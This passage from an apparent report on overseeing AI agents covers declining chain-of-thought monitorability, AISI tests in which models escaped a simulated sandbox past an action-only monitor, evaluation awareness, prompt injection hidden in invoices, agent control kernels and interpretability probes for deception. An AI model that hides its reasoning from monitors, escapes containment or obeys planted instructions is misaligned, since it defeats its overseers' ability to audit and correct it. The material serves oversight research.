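A second change is that newer models seem better at leaving things out of their written reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control this reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it, and thought such control unlikely to be a major risk for the time being. By September, it reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information, though it saw no evidence of messages concealed in innocent-looking text. AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting specified content, though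 they have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what can make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better before any further training can also do more without written reasoning, and some changes in network design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Since several of these causes are ordinary ways to improve a model,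 a developer may have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable.

AISI had warned of this in May 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It describes how developers and regulators could lose the ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

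### How far the criticism goes

Monitors that check only actions have also become less effective. AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the study, whose developer AISI did not name.

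These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every case that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

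Premise 1 is therefore well supported, and for agents the gap between tests and real use is wider than the 3/n bound alone implies. But this evidence casts much more doubt on tests that find no harm than on tests that find some. If a tester sees an agent push malicious code, the regulator knows the agent can do so in at least one setting, even if the true frequency is unknown. The regulator can ban or restrict the agent on that basis without knowing how it works internally.

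Real use can also supply evidence that tests cannot. An agent that is used ten million times a day and fails once in a million uses would fail about ten times a day, so a few days of records could reveal a problem that 10,000 tests would probably miss. This evidence comes from outside the model, and it is representative because it comes from the actual tasks. However, somebody has to recognise the failures, and can do so only after they have happened.

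Outside tests have weaknesses, but only direct comparisons can show whether inside evidence is better. The decline of written reasoning counts slightly against relying on the inside, since that text was the easiest internal evidence to read. Probes and other white-box tools do not depend on what a model writes, but researchers have to test them too, and the same statistical limits apply. A probe for deception that catches all of 100 known cases could still miss 3% of similar ones. Researchers usually have to stage those cases, and an agent that recognises a staged situation may have different activations there than during a real deception.

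## A design for agents with readable beliefs: the Semantic Manifold

Dumbrava's remark about moving beyond black-box regulation comes from the last of four papers he published between April and June 2025. The first, the monograph *Theoretical Foundations for Semantic Cognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Dumbrava, 2025), sets out the basic design. Two shorter papers propose ways to control the agent's beliefs, and the paper on sectoral coupling adds the numbers. Together they give us a specific design on which to test premises 3 and 4, that someone can produce a mechanistic model of an agent and use it to correct the agent's faults.

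Dumbrava's design, the Semantic Manifold, treats all the belief states an agent could be in as points in a space. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. The geometry is mostly an aid to thinking, and Dumbrava accepts that some versions of the design would not strictly be manifolds.

### Beliefs made of sentences

The agent's belief state, written φ, is a collection of sentences in a natural language such as English. A sentence may be an observation ("The light is green"), an inference, a goal, a rule or a comment on the agent's own thinking ("My previous estimate was inaccurate"). The main benefit for an overseer is that a person can read these sentences. A sentence may be linked to others that it supports or contradicts, and each has an anchoring strength that affects how long the agent keeps it.

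Every sentence has a sector and a level. The sector is the function the sentence serves. Perception holds what the agent has observed, planning holds its goals and intended actions, memory holds what it has recalled, and reflection holds its assessments of itself. The level is how general the sentence is. A security agent might believe at level 0 that one account had 400 failed logins in a minute, and at level 1 that somebody is trying to break in.

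Dumbrava calls the procedures that change beliefs operators. The main ones are:

- Observation encoding turns sensor readings or messages into sentences.
- Assimilation adds new sentences. It looks for contradictions with existing beliefs, decides which side to revise, and may add consequences of what the agent has learned.
- Abstraction turns specific beliefs into more general ones at a higher level, and elaboration turns general beliefs, such as a broad plan, into specific ones.
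- Retrieval brings stored beliefs back into use.
- Nullification makes the agent forget beliefs gradually, while annihilation erases a whole sector or the entire belief state at once.

Forgetting has the most exact definition. Each belief has a persistence d, which starts at 1 and decays unless something reinforces the belief:

d(t) = e^(−λt)

In the monograph's worked example, the decay rate is λ = 0.02/(1 + a), where a is the belief's anchoring strength, and the agent drops the belief once d falls below 0.1. This happens after ln(10)/λ units of time.

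The agent in the example has to check Sensor Alpha. It stores this goal with an anchoring of 10, its memory that the sensor was working five minutes earlier with an anchoring of 5, and its inference that the sensor is probably still working with an anchoring of 1. Without reinforcement, the inference lasts about 230 units of time, the memory about 690 and the goal about 1,270. A safety rule with an anchoring of 1 would also disappear after about 230 units, so an inspector would have to check both whether the agent holds a rule and how strongly the rule is anchored.

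The other operators are much less precisely defined. The outline of assimilation contains a function called "Contradict", which decides whether two sentences conflict, and another called "Elaborate", which supplies their consequences. Both stand for hard problems in understanding language. Craver's warning about words that fill gaps in a mechanistic model applies here. If a language model performs these functions, part of the agent becomes opaque again.

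### The coupling profile

In the paper on sectoral coupling, Dumbrava defines a coupling constant, gᵢⱼᵏ, as the strength and kind of influence that sector i has on sector j at level k. Activity in sector i promotes activity in sector j when the constant is positive and inhibits it when the constant is negative. When i and j are the same, the constant describes how a sector reinforces or dampens itself. The full set of constants is the agent's coupling profile, G. Couplings act only within a level, because abstraction and elaboration carry beliefs between levels.

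A drone might form the belief "Large obstacle detected 10m ahead". If its coupling from perception to planning at level 0 is high, it immediately plans to stop and climb. If the coupling is near zero, the belief has little direct effect on its plans, and the drone may first assess the situation.

Dumbrava sorts couplings into eight roles, which cover memory, planning, reflection, communication, the use of perceptions, the execution of actions, a sector's influence on itself, and emotion-like states that affect the other functions. Different coupling profiles should produce different "cognitive styles". A reactive agent has strong couplings from perception to planning and from planning to execution at level 0. A deliberative agent has strong couplings to and from reflection, and often moves beliefs between levels. If reflection reinforces itself too strongly and nothing dampens it, the agent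 may keep reviewing a plan without acting. These styles are predictions of the theory, and nobody has yet measured them in an agent.

### Estimating a coupling

Dumbrava proposes a three-phase procedure for measuring a coupling, and uses the drone's coupling from perception to planning as the example.

In the first phase, engineers choose the coupling and set up logs that record every relevant belief and operator with a timestamp. They fly the drone many times through a simulated course, varying the type, position and urgency of the obstacles.

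In the second phase, they match each obstacle belief with the plan that followed it, and record the delay and whether the plan was appropriate. They then choose a mathematical form for the influence of perception on planning and fit it to the data. Perception might trigger a plan that would not otherwise exist, change which manoeuvre the drone selects, or raise a continuous quantity such as urgency.

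In the third phase, the engineers test the fitted model on flights they held back. They calculate a confidence interval and, if they built the drone with a known coupling, compare the estimate with the true value. They also note whether the coupling changes with circumstances, such as the drone's speed.

This is an ordinary and sensible way to fit a model, but the numbers for the three forms of influence measure different things. A 0.9 for how reliably an obstacle triggers a plan can't be compared with a 0.9 for a rise in urgency. Dumbrava gives no common scale, although putting couplings side by side in a profile seems to require one.

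### The cybersecurity agent

The paper's main numerical example is an agent that defends a computer network. It has three sectors (perception, planning and reflection) and three levels (concrete, tactical and strategic). Each level has nine couplings, which form a 3 × 3 matrix with a row for each influencing sector and a column for each influenced one. Dumbrava gives matrices for levels 0 and 1 and predicts the one for level 2:

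| Influence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Rule for the next level | Predicted level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception → perception | 0.2 | 0.2 | unchanged | 0.2 |
| Perception → planning | 0.9 | 0.5 | × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Perception → reflection | 0.1 | 0.8 | × 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Planning → perception | 0.1 | 0.2 | unchanged | 0.2 |
| Planning → planning | 0.3 | 0.4 | unchanged | 0.4 |
| Planning → reflection | 0.1 | 0.3 | unchanged | 0.3 |
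| Reflection → perception | 0.0 | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.1 |
| Reflection → planning | 0.2 | 0.7 | × 1.1 | 0.77 |
| Reflection → reflection | 0.4 | 0.5 | × 1.2 | 0.60 |

At level 0, the agent works by reflex, because what it perceives goes almost straight into its plans. At level 1, perception mainly affects reflection, which then guides planning. This trend is predicted to continue, with the agent becoming more deliberate still when it thinks about strategy.

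The general form of the rule is

G⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Mₖ G⁽ᵏ⁾

where G⁽ᵏ⁾ is a list of the couplings at level k and Mₖ, the propagation matrix, turns it into the list for the next level. Dumbrava suggests using the rule as an alarm. Suppose engineers measure level 2 and find that the coupling from perception to reflection is 0.30 instead of 0.88. Something may have stopped the agent from reflecting on strategic threats, and they could investigate before it made a bad decision.

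All these numbers are invented for illustration. Dumbrava presents the first two matrices as estimates from the agent's logs, but he leaves building test agents to future work and says he assumes the rule for simplicity.

The rule does not fit the example's own data. Applied to level 0, it predicts a coupling from perception to reflection of 0.11 at level 1, where the table has 0.8, and a coupling from reflection to planning of 0.22, where the table has 0.7. Each step between levels can have its own matrix, so the step from 1 to 2 might follow a different rule from the step from 0 to 1. But then levels 0 and 1 provide no evidence about the step from 1 to 2, and engineers would have to measure level 2 to learn its rule. Even that would not generally be enough, because a matrix that turns nine couplings into nine others has 81 entries, and one pair of measured levels supplies only nine equations.

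The rule cannot hold at every level either. If reflection's influence on itself grew by a fifth at each level, it would pass 1 at level 5 and keep growing. But Dumbrava hypothesises that all couplings eventually fall to zero, because a finite agent can hold no beliefs above some level. He expects the true relationship to be non-linear and offers the matrix only as a first approximation.

A more practical alarm would compare level 2 with its own past values in normal operation. The propagation rule would be useful only when the lower levels had changed for a good reason and engineers wanted to know how much level 2 should change in response.

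Either alarm would need a threshold, which the paper doesn't provide. Suppose it sounds when any coupling falls outside the range that contains 95% of its normal measurements. With nine couplings and independent errors, a healthy agent would set it off in 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, of checks. The engineers would also have to work out what caused each alarm, because Dumbrava says a deviation could come from either a developing fault or the activation of a safety mechanism.

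### Filtering and inserting beliefs

The companion papers propose two controls. *Belief Filtering for Epistemic Control in Linguistic State Space* (Dumbrava, 2025) describes filters that admit or exclude each sentence according to its meaning. A whitelist admits only approved kinds of belief, and a blacklist excludes forbidden ones. For example, if a delivery drone generated the plan "Fly through designated no-fly zone to shorten route", a blacklist would remove the sentence, and the drone would have to look for another route.

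A filter can act when the agent takes in information, recalls a memory, reflects or makes a plan. It can also act on a single sector, for instance by screening plans but not perceptions. It could prevent an error instead of correcting one afterwards. A log of rejected sentences would help an investigator find out what the agent had considered.

Dumbrava acknowledges that filters could misread ambiguous sentences, block useful ideas, or fail against an agent that learns to word its beliefs differently. A filter that searches for "no-fly zone" would miss "Take the direct route over the airfield". A trained classifier might catch both, but it would be another opaque network with its own errors.

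One of his examples also shows how a filter could do harm. An agent believes that its main server is online, then receives an alert that the server is offline. The filter detects the contradiction and may quarantine the alert or give it less weight, which would delay a correct warning if the server is down.

The second control adds beliefs. In *Belief Injection for Epistemic Control in Linguistic State Space* (Dumbrava, 2025), an overseer writes a sentence and passes it to the agent's assimilation operator:

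φ_new = A(φ_current, φ_injected)

The overseer can add the sentence immediately or only when it suits the agent's situation, place it in a particular sector, or set it to expire. When markets become volatile, an overseer might instruct a trading agent to switch to a conservative strategy. A question placed in the reflection sector could prompt an agent to check whether its recent actions match its values. Dumbrava recommends that inserted beliefs pass through the filters first.

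Inserting a belief is less reliable than giving a command. If the new belief conflicts with existing ones, assimilation might keep a strongly anchored old belief instead. Dumbrava also warns that one new sentence could change distant parts of the belief state in unforeseen ways, and that attackers could insert beliefs through the same channel.

### From weights to couplings

Engineers could set some couplings directly in an agent made of separate, hand-written parts. In a neural network they can change only the weights, and nobody knows which weights produce a given coupling. The "G-Map" that Dumbrava proposes is a second neural network that would take the agent's weights, W, and predict its coupling profile. Engineers would choose a target profile and adjust the weights to reduce the difference

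‖G-Map(W) − G_target‖

In this way they could train an agent to be more deliberate, for example, by specifying stronger couplings between reflection and planning.

Training the G-Map would require many agents whose profiles had already been estimated. To reduce this work, Dumbrava suggests finding different sets of weights that produce the same profile, so that one estimate could serve for several agents. He calls finding them a significant theoretical hurdle.

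Training an agent against such a predictor could also shift its weights to values for which the G-Map is wrong, so that the predicted profile improves but the real one does not. Engineers would have to measure the couplings again after training, and the CAST trial is a reason to test the agent's behaviour as well.

### Three claims about governance

Dumbrava claims, first, that knowing G would allow targeted interventions. If an agent kept reviewing the same plan because reflection reinforced itself too strongly, an overseer could dampen the loop by inserting a belief into that sector, without retraining the whole agent. Filters and inserted beliefs would also ease the shortage of responses that Ashby's law describes, if the agency or developer could use them correctly.

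A second use is to predict the effects of a control before applying it. In the invented figures for level 1, for example, perception influences planning directly, with a strength of 0.5, and also through reflection. If influences multiply along a path and add up across paths, the indirect route has a strength of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so an engineer who blocked only the direct route would leave more than half of the total influence in place. The agent's outputs alone might not reveal this. But influences may not combine so simply in an agent that reasons in sentences.

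The third claim is that designers could make agents governable from the start by choosing profiles that favour caution in safety-critical work. This depends on a link between an agent's profile and its conduct. (Whether the profile would be stable is a separate calculation on the same matrices.) But a coupling measures how strongly one sector affects another, not what those sectors' beliefs are. An agent with strong links between reflection and planning might think carefully about how to protect its users or about how to avoid detection.

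An overseer would therefore have to read the sentences as well. Dumbrava suggests adding a sector for ethical principles and giving it enough influence over planning and execution. The agent's safety would then depend on which principles that sector contained and how the operators interpreted them.

### Whether anyone could measure the profile

Dumbrava calls the number of couplings a "parameter explosion". An agent with S sectors and K levels has S² × K of them, so the cybersecurity agent has 3² × 3 = 27. An appendix adds nine possible sectors, including knowledge, goals, social reasoning and ethics, to the basic four. An agent with all 13 sectors and five levels would have 13² × 5 = 845 couplings. A full propagation matrix for each of the four steps between levels would have 169² = 28,561 entries.

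The 845 couplings are far fewer than the billions of weights in a language model, but each one needs its own evidence. At a hundred flights or test runs per coupling, the profile would take 84,500 runs, though one run could often supply data for several couplings. Dumbrava suggests concentrating on the strongest couplings or assuming that most are zero. That would make the work manageable, but it could miss a weak or unexpected coupling that matters in an accident.

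More data would not always settle the values, because different profiles can fit the same observations. Suppose an obstacle raises planning activity by 0.5 in each of two drones. In the first, perception acts on planning directly with a strength of 0.5. In the second, the direct influence is 0.1, and the other 0.4 comes through reflection (0.8 × 0.5). If the engineers can see only the obstacles and the plans, they cannot tell the drones apart, even though the first acts by reflex and the second mostly deliberates.

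Switching off reflection would distinguish the two drones, because the first's response would stay at 0.5 while the second's would fall to 0.1. A mechanistic model has to pass this kind of test, and someone with access to the agent's parts could run it. Dumbrava also proposes estimating couplings from behaviour or from the agent's written output when logs are unavailable. A regulator with only black-box access would have to use those methods, which are the least able to tell such profiles apart.

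The couplings may also change while the agent works, because Dumbrava defines each one as a function of the belief state, gᵢⱼᵏ(φ). He expects the values to stay near their baseline as long as the agent's beliefs do. But a profile from routine flights might be wrong in the unusual situations that regulators have most reason to worry about, such as an attack or a conflict between instructions.

An agent's belief that it is being tested could change the couplings, so evaluation awareness could distort these measurements too. An inspector would have some protection if the agent always recorded that belief as a sentence, but this depends on whether the sentences include everything that influences the agent.

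### Do the sentences cause the behaviour?

Readable beliefs help an overseer only if the agent acts on them. A company could attach a readable record of beliefs to an ordinary neural network, and that record might usually be accurate without influencing what the network does. Filtering the record would then leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

How far an inspector can rely on the agent's readable beliefs depends on how engineers build it. Dumbrava describes several options. In a symbolic version, explicit rules or searches operate on the stored beliefs, so deleting a belief changes what the rules can do. Another version stores beliefs as embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent meaning. Any sentence an inspector reads would then be a translation, which could be wrong. Hybrid versions combine the two.

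Dumbrava also suggests using large language models for particular operators, such as encoding observations or elaborating beliefs. The sentences in the belief state would then have some influence, because the model receives them as input. But the model's weights also affect the result, and they may contain knowledge and tendencies that don't appear in the belief state. A model that reasons well without writing out its steps could choose a plan that way, then add it to the planning sector with a harmless reason that had little to do with the choice.

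Engineers could check this by deleting a belief, or replacing it with its opposite, and seeing whether the agent's actions change as they would expect from the sentence. They could also reword a belief without changing its meaning. If the agent then acted differently, something other than the meaning would be affecting its actions. It would be harder to show that no important influence bypasses the sentences, because deleting beliefs one at a time tests only the influences that the agent has written down.

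Belief injection would make such experiments convenient, because an engineer could insert the belief "Large obstacle detected 10m ahead" when the way was clear and watch what the drone did. Dumbrava lists tracing the causal effect of an inserted belief as an open question. The monograph describes the framework as "largely theoretical", and none of the four papers reports trying these tests on a working agent.

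## Agents and networks built to be inspected

The Semantic Manifold is still only a proposal, but engineers have built simpler agents on a similar principle, with labelled parts around a language model and records that a person can read. This approach already works with ordinary language models. Other researchers have tried to make the network itself readable by training it with far fewer connections, which has so far produced small networks that do simple tasks.

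### The Structured Cognitive Loop

In the common ReAct design, a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling tools, and the growing text also serves as its memory. *Structured Cognitive Loop for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. A user tells an agent to choose San Francisco if it is above 77°F, otherwise Miami if it is above 82°F, and otherwise New York. The agent finds that San Francisco is at 74°F and Miami at 84°F. It then checks Miami again, loses track of the first reading and chooses New York instead of Miami.

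Kim's Structured Cognitive Loop (SCL) divides the work among four modules:

- Cognition is the language model. It proposes the next action and cites the stored facts that support it.
- Control checks whether the proposal's preconditions hold, rejects repeated calls and decides when the task is finished.
- Action calls the tool and reports the result, including any failure.
- Memory keeps observations, judgements and results outside the model, with their times and sources.

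If the model proposes a flight to Miami because the stored temperature is above 77°F, the controller can look up that temperature before it allows the booking, and a reviewer can do the same afterwards.

Kim compared SCL with four prompt-based agents that used the same language model and tools. Each agent did 120 tasks of each of three kinds: choosing a destination by temperature, writing an email and sending it only if the recipient was in a contact list, and generating an image only if a condition held.

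| Agent | Tasks completed correctly | Redundant tool calls per task | Tasks in which it reused earlier observations correctly | Unsupported statements per 100 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 86.3% | 0.47 | 86% | 1.2 |
| ReAct | 74.1% | 0.96 | 72% | 4.8 |
| ReAct, minimal instructions | 70.5% | 1.12 | 68% | 5.2 |
| ReAct with a document store | 76.8% | 0.89 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Self-Ask with search | 73.9% | 0.94 | 73% | 4.6 |

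On the travel task, SCL's success rate fell to 80.1% without the external memory and to 78.6% without the controller. Without either, SCL did about as well as the prompt-based agents, so both parts seem to help.

Kim calls the gains modest and the evidence preliminary. The tasks were short, nearly all the runs used one language model, and no tool gave deliberately misleading answers. SCL's model also had instructions to base every proposal on stored evidence. Kim attributes part of the fall in unsupported statements to those instructions rather than to the architecture.

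SCL usually failed because the model proposed a bad action. The controller checks whether an action is allowed, but it can miss that the action is pointless or wrong. Kim's walkthrough seems to contain such a case. The user asks for a flight if one or both of two cities are hot, an email if neither is, and "otherwise" a drawing of the weather. The flight and email conditions cover every possibility, so the agent should never draw anything. Yet after booking a flight, the model proposes a drawing, and the controller approves it as an optional extra. The log of that run is complete and easy to read, but it shows every step as approved, including the drawing.

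### Fixed rules or rules the agent reads

*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter framework called ArbiterOS. It treats the language model as an unreliable processor whose internal state nobody can read. A conventional program, the kernel, runs the agent and takes back control after every step. A rule might require a verification step between any text the model generates and any call to a high-stakes tool. The model can't skip that step, because the kernel controls what runs next.

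The kernel also checks the form of the model's output. If a payment tool expects a name, an account number and an amount, the kernel rejects anything else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still trick the model into putting a malicious value in a valid field, so the kernel has to check the content too. Where no fixed rule can do that, they suggest using a second language model as a judge and having a person review the cases where its confidence is low. This adds another opaque component to the system. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a different design, where fixed rules would be predictable but hard to extend.

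ArbiterOS was a proposal without test results. Several of the same researchers then built a working version, Arbiter-K. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 1,914 recorded attacks that had succeeded against other agents. Arbiter-K labels data from untrusted sources, such as web pages, and anything the model derives from that data. Labelled data can't be used in a high-stakes action until a fixed check or a person clears it.

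The researchers replayed each attack up to the dangerous step. OpenClaw, an agent framework, blocked 6.2% of these steps with its built-in protections and 93.0% with Arbiter-K added. Mistaken blocks rose from 22 to 35 out of 312 harmless steps, mostly where the agent was sending information or handing over work. Rules that judged each action separately also caught 93.0% when used alone, so tracking the data from step to step added little in this test. A replay can't show whether an attacker who knew the rules could get around them, or whether the agent could still finish its task after a block.

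*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and has the agent apply the rules itself. Before each consequential action, software adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions. The rules come in four layers: rules for all agents, for one workflow, for one agent, and for temporary conditions such as a supply disruption. The model reasons about whether the action is allowed, then takes it, revises it or refers it to a person. Bandara and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who can apply a policy to unforeseen cases because they understand its purpose.

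They tested this "neurocognitive governance" in a supermarket supply-chain system, running each of four scenarios ten times with different wording. The agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. It made one mistake with a $45,000 purchase order and one with a supplier not on the approved list. In both cases, it retrieved the right rules and recognised the conflict, but reasoned to the wrong decision.

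The agent should have referred 20 cases to a person but referred only 19, all of which were justified, as Bandara and colleagues stress. In one run, it failed to refer the $45,000 order, although a rule required human approval for anything above $10,000. A kernel that compared the two numbers would have caught this every time. The scenario was run only ten times, so the agent's true failure rate on such orders could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

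The experiment does not support the claim that rules inside the agent's reasoning are more robust than rules outside it, because Bandara and colleagues did not test a version with outside rules. They cite the unapproved supplier as a case of the agent applying a rule to a new situation, but the written rule already allowed contact only with suppliers on the list. They recommend adding fixed enforcement where a rule must always hold. The agent's reasoning log was complete in all 40 runs, including the two that the agent got wrong.

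*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for coding agents, combines the two approaches. Fixed policies settle the requests they cover, and a separate language model judges the rest. That model receives the user's task, the proposed tool call and the agent's stated rationale, but not the agent's internal reasoning. A plausible but false rationale might therefore mislead it.

### Control at the joints

These designs all put their checks where one part of the agent hands something to another. Montes (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, calls such places seams. Examples are the handover from planner to executor, from stored memory to later use, and from the model's output to a tool. An agent is structurally governable if the people responsible can observe, interrupt, audit and steer it at its seams before it does something irreversible. Montes sets four conditions:

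- People can reconstruct what happened well enough to diagnose a fault.
- They can intervene at the seams that matter.
- They can trace permissions, stored records and delegated authority to a source, and revoke them.
- They can redirect, restrict or stop the agent without losing too much of its useful work.

Montes also asks who can do these things, which Ruddell's definition of governability leaves open. A company might be able to freeze an agent's memory and revoke its tools, while its customers can only close the window. A regulatory agency would have to determine whether it could do any of these things itself or only request them.

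Stored memory is one reason an off switch may not be enough. If an agent saves a false note and acts on it, stopping and restarting the agent leaves the note in place, where it may cause the same mistake again. Operators also need to be able to find and delete the note.

Montes says that none of this requires fully interpreting the network's internal representations. By this standard, an agent with an opaque model but well-monitored connections between its parts can be more governable than a simpler agent whose decisions all pass through a single hidden part. The position paper suggests ways to measure structural governability but does not show that agents that score well cause less harm.

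### An agent that pays an invoice

Suppose a company's agent reads and pays emailed invoices. Its language model proposes each payment, and a fixed program checks that the supplier and bank account match the company's register, the amount fits within an open purchase order, and the invoice has not already been paid. Payments above $10,000 also need a manager's approval.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
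| The model proposes paying an invoice twice | Blocked, because the invoice number is in the payment record |
| A forged email gives a new bank account | Blocked, because the account doesn't match the register |
| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay $45,000 | Blocked, or sent to a manager if the purchase order is large enough |
| The model misreads $4,800 as $8,400 | Blocked if the purchase order is for $4,800 |
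| The supplier never delivered the goods | Paid |
| At the model's suggestion, a supplier bills $18,000 as two invoices of $9,000 | Both paid, without a manager's approval |
| The model pays one supplier promptly and keeps another waiting | Nothing to block |

The company could stop the payments for undelivered goods by checking delivery records, and could catch the split bill by adding up payments to each supplier. But somebody has to think of these rules, and may do so only after the company has lost money.

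The delayed payments to the supplier are a harder case, because each payment the model does propose is proper and the program can't check the ones it fails to propose. A review of several months of records could reveal the pattern but not its cause. The agent may have saved a mistaken note about the supplier, or an earlier email may have contained a hidden instruction. An investigator could find either one in the agent's records, remove it and see whether the delays stop.

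The cause might instead lie in the model's weights, for example if the supplier's name resembles that of a company known for fraud. The log would then contain only the reason the model gave, such as "awaiting confirmation", which might be unrelated to the cause. Submitting identical invoices under two names could show that the name matters, but not which other names have the same effect.

A readable frame therefore gives the company control over what the agent may do and a record of what it did, but it doesn't explain why the model proposes one payment over another. The frame might be enough for a regulator concerned only with unauthorised transfers. A regulator that also wants to know whether the agent treats suppliers fairly, or conceals its aims, would need to test the model extensively or understand its internal workings as well.

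### Networks with most of their connections removed

In an ordinary "dense" neural network, almost every possible connection between neighbouring parts has a nonzero weight, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. A neuron with few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

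The networks were transformers, the type used for language models, trained to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They usually reduced the number of weights they kept gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The researchers then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse networks than in dense ones that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the network did the task much worse.

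The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that brings forward information from earlier text) uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value. The copied value determines which mark the network writes.

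Another circuit determines whether a list in code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the result passes a threshold. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with one bracket too few. The network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. The explanation meets a demanding test for a mechanistic model because it predicted a failure on inputs unlike those the researchers had used to find the circuit.

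Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense networks of equal ability. At a given size, networks with more zero weights also make worse predictions. Larger networks ease this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even in these small networks, each circuit they examined closely took about a day of a researcher's time.

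Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense network by training a small sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

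Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined small sparse networks more thoroughly in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They asked whether single weights have a describable role across all the text a network handles, not just in one chosen task. To test this, they set a weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to identify such places, and the researchers tested the program on new text.

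By the study's strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' networks had a reliable short description. The figure was 9.6% for a newer sparse network trained on simple stories, 1.5% for its dense counterpart, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a dense language model with about 70 million weights. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the sparse networks most of the sampled weights had no reliable short description. Even a reliable description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

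Researchers have explained circuits in these networks that choose quotation marks, count brackets or track the type of a variable. The language model in an invoice agent would be dense and much larger. To learn why it keeps one supplier waiting, an investigator would have to study that model as ordinary training produced it.

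## How researchers read the inside of a trained network

The parts of an ordinary language model have no labels, so researchers have to reverse engineer it to build a mechanistic model of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

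Researchers mostly work with activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input such as an invoice. Each layer (a stage of the calculation) produces a list of several thousand of these numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Below, h stands for one such list.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes h and gives the probability that some property, such as deception, is present:

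p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe has one weight in w for each number in h. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. If h were only (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. To find w and b, researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, then adjust w and b until p is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed h.

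A probe alone finds only a correlate, and it may be the wrong one. If all the deceptive examples happened to be about money, the probe might detect talk of money rather than deception. To test for a cause, researchers have to change h in the direction of w and see whether the model behaves differently. They also can't train a probe for a fault they haven't thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds parts that nobody specified in advance. Researchers developed it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores each concept as a direction, or pattern across many neurons, and stores more directions than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts as directions 120° apart.

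The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It first computes how strongly each feature i is present, then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = d₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the pattern that the autoencoder looks for, and dᵢ is the direction that it adds back, with a fixed length of 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the loss as small as possible:

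L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the total strength of the active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but increases the error.

The autoencoder produces a short list of active features for each token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the label is a hypothesis. The feature is also only a correlate until someone tests it, because the loss depends on how well the features rebuild h, not on whether later layers use them. Researchers can test a feature by switching it off in the network, but they can't do this for anything the autoencoder failed to capture.

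### Attribution graphs

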